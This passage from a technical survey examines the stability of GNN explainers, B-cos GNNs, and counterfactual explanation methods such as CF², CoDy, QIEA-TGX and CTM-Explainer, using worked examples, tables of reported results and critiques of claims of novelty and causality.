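It is unknown how often trained explainers end up with such accidental codes. Azzolin and colleagues experimented only with self-interpretable models, and Jethani and colleagues tested jointly trained methods on synthetic data and images, not graphs.

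### Explanations that change from run to run

If an explainer returns different subgraphs on two runs, a user has reason to doubt both. GNNX-Bench (Kosan et al., ICLR 2024) tested this systematically for seven factual explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, TAGExplainer, GEM, CF² and RCExplainer. The last two can balance factual and counterfactual objectives, but the benchmark used only their factual objective. It measured stability by the Jaccard index between two explanations. If two five-edge explanations share three of their seven distinct edges, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random choices of five edges from a 31-bond molecule would average about 0.1.

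The benchmark changes one thing at a time. It adds or deletes a few input edges, restarts the explainer from a different random seed, or replaces the target model with one of a different architecture. Every method had stability problems when the input was noisy, though some combined good fidelity with better stability than others. Kosan and colleagues also note that explainers started from different seeds give dissimilar explanations of the same GNN, because the explainers' loss functions have many local minima. No method preserved predictions best on every dataset, but Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer or GNNExplainer as the first choice.

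The three changes need different readings, because only the change of seed leaves both the model and its input as they were.

| What changes | Does the model's computation change? | What a low overlap can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer's random seed | No | The explainer hasn't settled, or several answers are equally good |
| A few edges of the input | Possibly, even if the label stays the same | Either of these, or the model now uses different evidence |
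| Architecture of the target model | Yes | Any of these, or the two models learned different rules |

Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer on the same trained model and graph and got weakly correlated rankings, so the disagreement came entirely from the explainer. This result belongs in the first row. A change of architecture is the hardest case to interpret. If one model uses nitro groups and the other uses rings, a faithful explainer should return different subgraphs for them.

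When the explanation changes after the input does, a user can often find out why by testing each explanation on the other input. Suppose an explainer returns A for the nitro-group molecule and B after someone deletes a bond in the ring. If the model's output for A is still about 0.90, the evidence the model can use hasn't changed, and the explainer has switched between two good explanations. If the deleted bond belonged to A, the switch to B may be correct. The index is zero in both cases because A and B share no edges.

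An explainer that withstands a few random deletions from a graph may still fail when someone chooses the deletions to mislead it. *Graph Neural Network Explanations Are Fragile* (2024) considers an adversary who makes small changes to a graph to alter the explanation while leaving the model's prediction unchanged.

Self-interpretable models have a related problem. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that a model given its own explanation as input can produce a different one, and that the two differ mainly in unimportant edges. If that holds generally, the edges that appear in both explanations are safer to report.

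Work on confidence-aware explanation, from 2025 onward, estimates how reliable each explanation is. The value of such an estimate depends on what it measures. Suppose a user runs GNNExplainer 20 times on the nitro-group molecule and gets A 11 times and B nine times. If confidence measures repeatability, A scores only 55 percent, even though it is certainly sufficient. In the frozen-model example, an explainer could return the carbon–carbon bond all 20 times and be wrong each time about what the model uses. An estimate fitted to planted motifs would predict only whether an explanation matches the motif.

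### Models built to be explained: B-cos GNNs

All three problems arise because a separate procedure, or a separate module, chooses the subgraph. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, avoid this choice by building a model whose output is already a sum of contributions from the input. They replace the usual layers with B-cos transforms, which earlier work had used for images and text. For an input vector x and a weight vector w of length 1, the transform returns

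‖x‖ · |c|^B · sgn(c)

where c is the cosine of the angle between x and w, and sgn(c) is its sign. At B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A higher B shrinks the output unless x points in nearly the same direction as w, or directly away from it.

The same output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights |c|^(B−1) · w that depend on x. Suppose x = (3, 4), w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2. The two vectors point the same way, so c is 1 and the output is 5, to which the first input contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. Stacking such layers and adding up messages from neighbours both preserve this property. The model's output is therefore an exact sum of contributions from each node's features, which one forward and one backward pass can compute.

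This removes some of the difficulties. No selector passes a code to a classifier, because the contributions come from the model's own computation. They are also the same every time for a given model and input. Both nitro groups can receive a share of the output, so the model doesn't have to leave one out.

"Exact" means only that the contributions add up to the output. Like MemExplainer's, these contributions can't be used to predict the output when part of the input is missing. If the second input in the example becomes 0, c falls to 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, not the 1.8 that the first input contributed before. A subgraph made of the top nodes therefore needs a separate check for sufficiency.

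Groß and colleagues point out that networks with the common ReLU activation can also be rewritten to give exact sums. They base their claim to better explanations on the alignment between weights and inputs, since a B-cos unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. They report that the contributions match known motifs better than explanations from GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and GSAT do, but this again measures agreement with the rule behind the labels. They also couldn't reproduce GSAT's published predictive performance on every dataset, so they compared against their own retrained version.

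Groß and colleagues report small losses in accuracy compared with an ordinary GIN. The setting B controls the tradeoff between predictive flexibility and interpretability. The layers must combine messages by a weighted sum, so they can't take a maximum. Like GSAT, the method can't explain an existing model.

The contributions also belong to node features, not edges, so the graph's structure affects the weights but receives no share of the output. In one test dataset, for example, each molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the label depends on which halogen it is and how far apart the two atoms sit on the ring. The benchmark's correct explanation consists of the six carbons and the two halogens, whatever the distance between them. A model can highlight those eight atoms and get a perfect score without showing the user how the spacing changed the prediction.

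## What counterfactual explanations add, and where they fail too

A chemist who wants to make a molecule harmless needs to know which change would alter the model's prediction. Unlike a sufficient subgraph, a counterfactual explanation identifies such a change. For the molecule with two nitro groups, A and B, the change is to remove both.

### Two models with opposite answers

Of the two invented classifiers described earlier, the either-group model labels a molecule "mutagenic" if it has just one of the nitro groups, A or B, while the both-groups model requires both.

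| | Smallest sufficient subgraph | Smallest removal that changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Either-group model | A, or B | A and B |
| Both-groups model | A and B | A, or B |

The reversal follows from a general rule. If adding parts to a sufficient subgraph never makes it insufficient, a removal changes the label exactly when it takes at least one part from every sufficient subgraph. The either-group model has two separate sufficient subgraphs, so the removal has to break both. Factual explanations are therefore smaller than counterfactual ones when evidence is redundant, and larger when the model needs several parts together. In the invented payment model with four equal neighbours, two edges are enough to preserve the label "fraudulent", but changing it takes three deletions.

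A factual explanation identifies what was enough to produce the model's decision, which helps someone who wants to know what else the model would flag. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the decision, which is more useful for redesigning a molecule or contesting a decision. Either can mislead a reader who takes it for the whole rule. For the model that requires both groups, "remove A" is a correct counterfactual, but it doesn't show that A has no effect without B.

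We can learn more from a factual and a counterfactual explanation together than from either alone. If A is sufficient for a prediction, and the smallest change that alters the prediction removes both A and B, then something outside A must be able to replace it.

### Learning which edges to delete: CF-GNNExplainer

CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic et al., 2022) adapts GNNExplainer to produce counterfactual explanations. It learns a mask over the edges and looks for the fewest deletions that change the predicted label. The optimization determines how many edges the explanation contains, so the user doesn't have to choose that number in advance.

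The smallest set of deletions that changes a prediction may include only part of the structure the model detected. If breaking one nitrogen–oxygen bond disables a nitro group, the smallest counterfactual for the either-group model removes one bond from each group. This counterfactual is correct, but a reader shown only those two bonds might not think of nitro groups. Tan and colleagues give a similar example, in which deleting three edges is enough to break up a nitrobenzene structure, but those edges don't describe it.

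### Requiring both conditions: CF²

Tan and colleagues designed CF² to find explanations that are both sufficient and necessary. It learns an edge mask M and a feature mask F by minimizing

‖M‖₁ + ‖F‖₁ + λ(α · L_f + (1 − α) · L_c)

The first two terms add up the mask weights, so they penalize size. L_f is the factual loss and L_c the counterfactual loss:

L_f = max(0, γ + P(s | explanation) − P(ŷ | explanation))

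L_c = max(0, γ + P(ŷ | remainder) − P(s | remainder))

Here ŷ is the originally predicted class, s is the most probable other class, and γ is a margin, set to 0.5. L_f is zero when the explanation alone gives ŷ a lead of at least 0.5 over every other class. L_c is zero when the rest of the graph gives another class a lead of at least 0.5 over ŷ. λ sets the weight of the two losses relative to the explanation's size, and α sets their weight relative to each other.

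For the either-group model, the losses are as follows:

| Explanation | Output on explanation | Output on remainder | L_f | L_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.32 |
| A+B | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| A+B+R | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The size penalty favours A+B over the full molecule. It also favours A over A+B, but only slightly. With λ = 1,000 and α = 0.6, the values used for one of the two molecule datasets in the original experiments, returning A alone would make the explanation two bonds smaller but add 528 to the loss.

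CF² would also return A+B for the both-groups model, since that model needs A+B and no other part of the molecule. Its single answer therefore doesn't show the difference that separate factual and counterfactual answers do. A user can find that difference by running the model on A alone.

The masks are soft during optimization. An edge with a weight of 0.3 counts for 0.3 in the explanation and 0.7 in the remainder. CF² applies a threshold of 0.5 only at the end, so the final subgraph needs to be checked separately, as with GNNExplainer.

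#### The 2022 results

Tan and colleagues use two measures to score explanations without relying on a planted motif. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of test cases in which the explanation alone preserves the predicted label. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which removing the explanation changes that label. The names come from causal inference, but both measures are simple percentages. The models being explained were three-layer GCNs.

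| Dataset | GNNExplainer, PN / PS | CF-GNNExplainer, PN / PS | CF², PN / PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 72 / 46 | 75 / 41 | 77 / 68 |
| Tree-Cycles | 100 / 60 | 100 / 32 | 100 / 82 |
| Mutag₀ | 72 / 97 | 96 / 7 | 97 / 100 |
| NCI1 | 92 / 62 | 97 / 31 | 100 / 64 |
| CiteSeer (edges) | 67 / 90 | 70 / 82 | 71 / 95 |

On Mutag₀, a set of molecules, CF-GNNExplainer's explanations were usually necessary but rarely sufficient: deleting the bonds it selected changed the label 96 percent of the time, but those bonds alone preserved it only 7 percent of the time. Its explanations averaged about eight bonds and covered 39 percent of the known motif, compared with 15 bonds and 85 percent for GNNExplainer. On Tree-Cycles, every method changed every prediction, so necessity doesn't distinguish between them there.

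CF² has the best balance in all five rows, partly because its loss includes both of the conditions that PN and PS measure, while each of the other methods optimizes only one. The molecules were also unusually clear-cut. Tan and colleagues rejected the NH2 group as a cause of mutagenicity in this dataset because the original laboratory study had left out the activation step that NH2 needs. They then kept only the mutagenic molecules that contain nitrobenzene and the harmless ones that don't. This left 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules and excluded the 1,953 that must be mutagenic for some other reason, which are harder for an explainer.

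The CF² experiments also left out PGExplainer on the grounds that it needs a known motif, although PGExplainer's training loss doesn't use one. The results predate most parametric explainers, so they are better evidence for combining the factual and counterfactual conditions than for choosing CF² today.

### CoDy: removing events until the prediction changes

*CoDy* (Gomm, Qu and Färber, 2025) applies counterfactual explanations to models of event histories. It searches for the smallest set of past events whose removal changes a link prediction. Like T-GNNExplainer, it uses Monte Carlo tree search and starts from the full history, but T-GNNExplainer looks for a small set of events to keep.

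CoDy considers up to 64 of the most recent events within range of the target model's layers. Each step down the search tree removes one more event. CoDy scores each set of removed events by how far it shifts the logit towards the opposite prediction, divided by the size of the original logit, so a score above 1 means the prediction has changed. The search combines this score with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried, and it doesn't extend a set that already changes the prediction. After at most 300 rounds, it returns the smallest set that changes the prediction or, if there is none, the set that moved the logit furthest.

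In the four-event example, the full history gave a logit of 2.0 for a message between Ann and Ben. Events e1 and e2 were their earlier messages, and either could substitute for the other. Event e3 was Ben's contact with Cal.

| Events removed | Logit | CoDy's score |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| e2 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| e3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| e2, e3 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| e1, e2 | −1.0 | 1.50 |
| e1, e2, e3 | −2.5 | 2.25 |

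The only pair that changes the prediction is e1 and e2, whereas T-GNNExplainer's factual answer was e2 and e3.

The example also shows why a greedy search can do worse than CoDy. GreeDy, the same researchers' baseline, removes the event with the largest effect at each step. It would remove e3, then e2, then e1, and return three events when two are enough. CoDy can go back and try the branch that starts with e2.

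#### CoDy and T-GNNExplainer compared

Gomm and colleagues tested both methods on two target models and three datasets: messages between students, posts on student forums, and Wikipedia edits. They scored correct and wrong predictions separately, and each cell in the table gives the two scores in that order. "Changed" is the percentage of predictions that changed when the explanation was removed, and "preserved" is the percentage that stayed the same when the model was given only the explanation. The paper calls the second measure fid−, but higher values are better. The CoDy column is for the variant that tries the closest and most recent events first.

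| Model and dataset | Changed, T-GNNExplainer | Changed, CoDy | Preserved, T-GNNExplainer | Preserved, CoDy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN, UCI-Messages | 10 / 25 | 20 / 41 | 82 / 83 | 72 / 95 |
| TGN, UCI-Forums | 5 / 28 | 44 / 36 | 57 / 72 | 69 / 93 |
| TGN, Wikipedia | 5 / 22 | 18 / 53 | 90 / 69 | 91 / 86 |
| TGAT, UCI-Messages | 14 / 8 | 32 / 33 | 76 / 91 | 61 / 100 |
| TGAT, UCI-Forums | 11 / 19 | 56 / 35 | 46 / 50 | 77 / 95 |
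| TGAT, Wikipedia | 8 / 24 | 18 / 35 | 87 / 84 | 83 / 96 |

CoDy was built to change predictions, and it changed more of them than T-GNNExplainer in all 12 comparisons. On TGN, its explanations contained 4 to 8 percent of the candidate events, compared with 29 to 43 percent for T-GNNExplainer's.

CoDy also preserved predictions more often than T-GNNExplainer in nine of the 12, although sufficiency is T-GNNExplainer's goal. Gomm and colleagues suggest that T-GNNExplainer may have done worse because it approximates its model calls. The sufficiency measure is also suspect for wrong predictions. A version of GreeDy that picks its candidates at random changed only 7 to 11 percent of TGN's wrong predictions, yet its explanations preserved 93 to 99 percent of them. If almost any small set of events preserves a wrong prediction, a high score is weak evidence that the chosen events matter. This may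 be because many of the errors are missed links, which a model with hardly any history would also miss.

Wrong predictions were mostly easier to change than correct ones. Gomm and colleagues explain that most of the history supports a correct prediction, so removing a few events leaves plenty of evidence. The same thing happens in the either-group model, on a smaller scale.

### An evolutionary search: QIEA-TGX

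In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Network via Quantum-Inspired Evolutionary Algorithm*, Mitani and Sasaki (2026) use one search method, QIEA-TGX, for both factual and counterfactual explanations. It covers events that happened and events that didn't. For a factual explanation, it looks for the events that best support the prediction on their own. For a counterfactual one, it looks for the events whose removal most undermines the prediction.

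The method runs on an ordinary computer. "Quantum-inspired" refers to how it stores probabilities. Each event has two numbers whose squares add to 1, and one square is the probability of selecting the event. This probability starts at 0.5 for every event. The search draws a set of events, runs the target model once, and keeps the set if it beats the best so far. If it doesn't, the search shifts the probabilities slightly towards the best set, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. It also keeps every probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so no event becomes certain or impossible. The search can draw events two steps away only if a selected event connects them to the target.

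These are independent probabilities, like those in GNNExplainer's edge mask. But QIEA-TGX always runs the model on actual sets of events and returns one it has tested, so it needs neither gradients nor a threshold.

The next table gives the average shift in probability when the explanation is removed. Explanations could contain up to 20 percent of the events.

| Dataset and model | Random search | T-GNNExplainer | GreeDy | QIEA-TGX |
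|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, TGAT | 0.335 | 0.286 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Wikipedia, TGN | 0.293 | 0.298 | 0.352 | 0.443 |
| Reddit, TGAT | 0.257 | 0.184 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Reddit, TGN | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.509 | 0.597 |

QIEA-TGX clearly outperforms GreeDy on TGN, matches it on TGAT, and takes much less time. Mitani and Sasaki didn't compare it with CoDy. Their headline gain of 31 percent is a rise in factual score from 0.064 to 0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

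An average shift also doesn't show how many predictions changed. If two predictions start at 0.95, an average shift of 0.45 can mean that one fell to 0.05 and the other didn't move, or that both fell to 0.50. QIEA-TGX maximizes the shift within a size limit, which makes a changed label likely but doesn't require one, so a user has to check whether the label changed.

### Scores that stand in for a changed label: TemGX and CTM-Explainer

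TemGX, presented at ICLR 2026 in *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference*, needs no training. It is based on influence maximization, the problem of choosing a small set of nodes from which influence spreads furthest through a network. Its measure combines influence through the graph's structure with a decay over time, and its algorithms have guarantees on the score they reach.

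Those guarantees are about the measure, and they apply to the target model only as far as the measure reflects the model's behaviour. In the four-event example, a steep decay would favour the recent events e3 and e4 over e1, which was 17 days old, even though e1 belongs to the only pair whose removal changes the prediction.

CTM-Explainer, by Zhao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that builds a set of changes by picking one event at a time. The reward for each pick depends on how much the change affects the target model's output.

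Zhao and colleagues write the published reward both as the rise in the output's entropy and as a divergence between the outputs before and after the change. They treat the two formulas as equivalent, but the results can differ widely. Suppose a removal lowers the probability of the original label from 0.95 to 0.50. Both formulas then give 0.49. If the probability falls to 0.05 instead, the divergence is 2.65 but the entropy doesn't rise, because entropy doesn't depend on which class is more probable. A policy trained on the entropy version would receive no reward for such a clear counterfactual. The divergence has a milder fault, since it also rewards changes that make the model more confident in its original answer.

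The evaluation compares CTM-Explainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and T-GNNExplainer, none of which searches for counterfactuals. Each method chose from 20 candidate events. CTM-Explainer had the largest average effect in eight of ten combinations of dataset and model, while T-GNNExplainer did better on both synthetic datasets when the model was TGN. When measured by the area across explanation sizes, CTM-Explainer led in seven combinations. The paper doesn't report how often the label changed.

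On the real datasets, a version of CTM-Explainer with an untrained, randomly initialized policy scored very close to the full method. On Reddit with TGAT, for example, the best scores were −8.39 and −8.42, where lower is better. Training, and with it the reward, seems to contribute little on these datasets. One likely reason is that the best score may come from an explanation of any size up to 95 percent of the 20 candidate events, and two sets near that limit can hardly differ. The method is fast, however. On Wikipedia with TGN, it took about 0.14 seconds per explanation, compared with 21 seconds for T-GNNExplainer.

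### The claims "first" and "causal"

Qu and colleagues released the first version of CoDy and GreeDy, two counterfactual methods for explaining a trained temporal GNN, in March 2024. The journal received the CTM-Explainer manuscript in May 2025, yet Zhao and colleagues describe CTM-Explainer as, to their knowledge, the first such method. Their paper doesn't discuss CoDy in its review of related work or include it among its baselines.

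CoDy's claim to be first holds only for event histories. Prenkaj, Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues had already published GRACIE (2024), which combines classification with counterfactual explanation for graphs that change in snapshots.

CTM-Explainer measures an "individual causal effect" by changing an event in the model's input and comparing the outputs. This intervention establishes that the event affects the model's output, but it can't show that the event caused anything in the world.

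Zhao and colleagues blur this distinction in their main example, in which a model predicts that a user will join a high-risk organization. The user had earlier made a specific inquiry, and they suggest that changing it could show whether the risk of joining would fall. Deleting the inquiry from the data might well lower the predicted risk, since a model can rely on a symptom as easily as on a cause. But if the user inquired because they had already decided to join, preventing the inquiry would not make them less likely to join.

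Other papers make the same mistake. Gomm and colleagues describe a student who would not have posted in one mathematics forum without an earlier post in another. Mitani and Sasaki conclude that a Wikipedia user would have edited a page if certain other edits hadn't happened. In both cases, the evidence supports only a claim about what the model would have predicted.

### Several changes, or none

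Like factual explanations, counterfactual ones need not be unique. In the payment model, deleting any three of the four edges changes the label, so there are four equally small counterfactual explanations. If a label requires any ten of 20 interchangeable edges, changing it takes 11 deletions, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them.

The Wikipedia user example suggests that near-ties also occur in trained models. GreeDy removed nine events and shifted the probability by 0.854. QIEA-TGX removed ten events, including some that GreeDy kept, and shifted it by 0.855. With scores this close, there are no good grounds for presenting either set as *the* reason for the prediction.

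Having several counterfactuals to choose from can help someone who wants to act on an explanation. For example, a customer whose account was flagged may be able to undo one transaction but not another. However, most of these methods return only one counterfactual.

A search may also find no counterfactual. In the table above, CoDy changed between 18 and 56 percent of predictions. Its lowest rate was for correct predictions on Wikipedia, where it failed 82 percent of the time. On static graphs, CF-GNNExplainer failed for about a quarter of the BA-Shapes predictions.

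A failed search doesn't prove that no small change exists. With 64 candidate events, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 sets of three, and CoDy tests at most 300 sets. It also never considers older events. But sometimes no such change exists, as when the model returns the same label for every part of the history.

When CoDy finds no counterfactual, it returns a short list of the events that moved the logit most. A successful explanation is also a short list of events, so a user who isn't told which kind it is will think the model would have decided otherwise without those events. Every counterfactual explanation should therefore state the new output and whether the label changed.

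### Changes that can't be made, and flips that mean little

Deleting bonds can leave something that isn't a molecule. In GNNX-Bench, Kosan and colleagues checked whether the altered graphs were still connected, as real molecules nearly always are. They concluded that current counterfactual explainers often fail to offer feasible changes because they violate such structural constraints. The test is lenient, since a connected graph can still have a carbon atom with an impossible number of bonds.

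Deleting events can also make a history impossible. For example, an explainer can delete a suspicious transfer but keep the refund that followed, which leaves a refund for a payment that never happened. On Wikipedia, it can delete the edit that introduced an error and keep the one that corrected it.

How useful an impossible counterfactual is depends on the user's purpose. A molecule that cannot exist can still show which bonds affect a model's prediction, but it is useless to a chemist looking for one to synthesize.

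Impossible inputs also make it unclear why the label changed. In the earlier example of distribution shift, removing the nitro group changes the label, but so does removing the carbon skeleton. The skeleton is therefore a valid counterfactual by definition, even though harmless molecules have one too. Removing it changes the label only because the remaining fragment is unlike anything the model was trained on.

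Counterfactual explanations are less prone to this problem than factual ones in one respect. Removing two bonds from a 31-bond molecule leaves 29, while a factual explanation of the same size keeps only two. The preference for small changes also helps in the example, where the nitro group has two bonds and the skeleton has ten.

But a small change can still exploit a quirk of the model. Gomm and colleagues list finding adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction, among the uses of counterfactuals. A deletion that works this way reveals a real weakness but poorly explains how the model usually makes predictions. Replacing the removed part with something ordinary can help tell the cases apart. If the prediction also changes when a hydrogen atom replaces the nitro group, the missing bonds alone are unlikely to be the cause.

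### Predictions that only an addition can change

Most of these methods only delete parts of the graph, so they can't explain a prediction that rests on something being absent. If a model calls a molecule harmless because it has no nitro group, no deletion will add one. Similarly, if a model predicts no message between two people because they have never been in contact, deleting events won't create that contact. Deletion can turn a "no" into a "yes" only if some of the deleted events counted against the link, as e4 did slightly in the four-event example.

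Explainers that also add edges, like the one in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, can explain such predictions. InduCE, another explainer for static graphs, uses reinforcement learning to choose among the possible deletions and additions, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

Additions greatly enlarge the search. A molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has 31 possible deletions but 404 possible additions, one for each pair of atoms without a bond. There are 465 possible pairs of deletions, but 94,395 possible pairs of changes when additions are included. Most of the added bonds would be chemically impossible, so although additions let the method explain more predictions, they also make feasibility harder to ensure.

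An explainer that adds an event to a history has to choose two participants, a time and often a set of features. CTM-Explainer can add an event only if both participants exist at that time and the event is within two graph steps and two time units of the target. These rules exclude the most obvious impossibilities, but they still allow a refund without a payment. All of the paper's quantitative comparisons use only removals, so they don't show how well the additions work.
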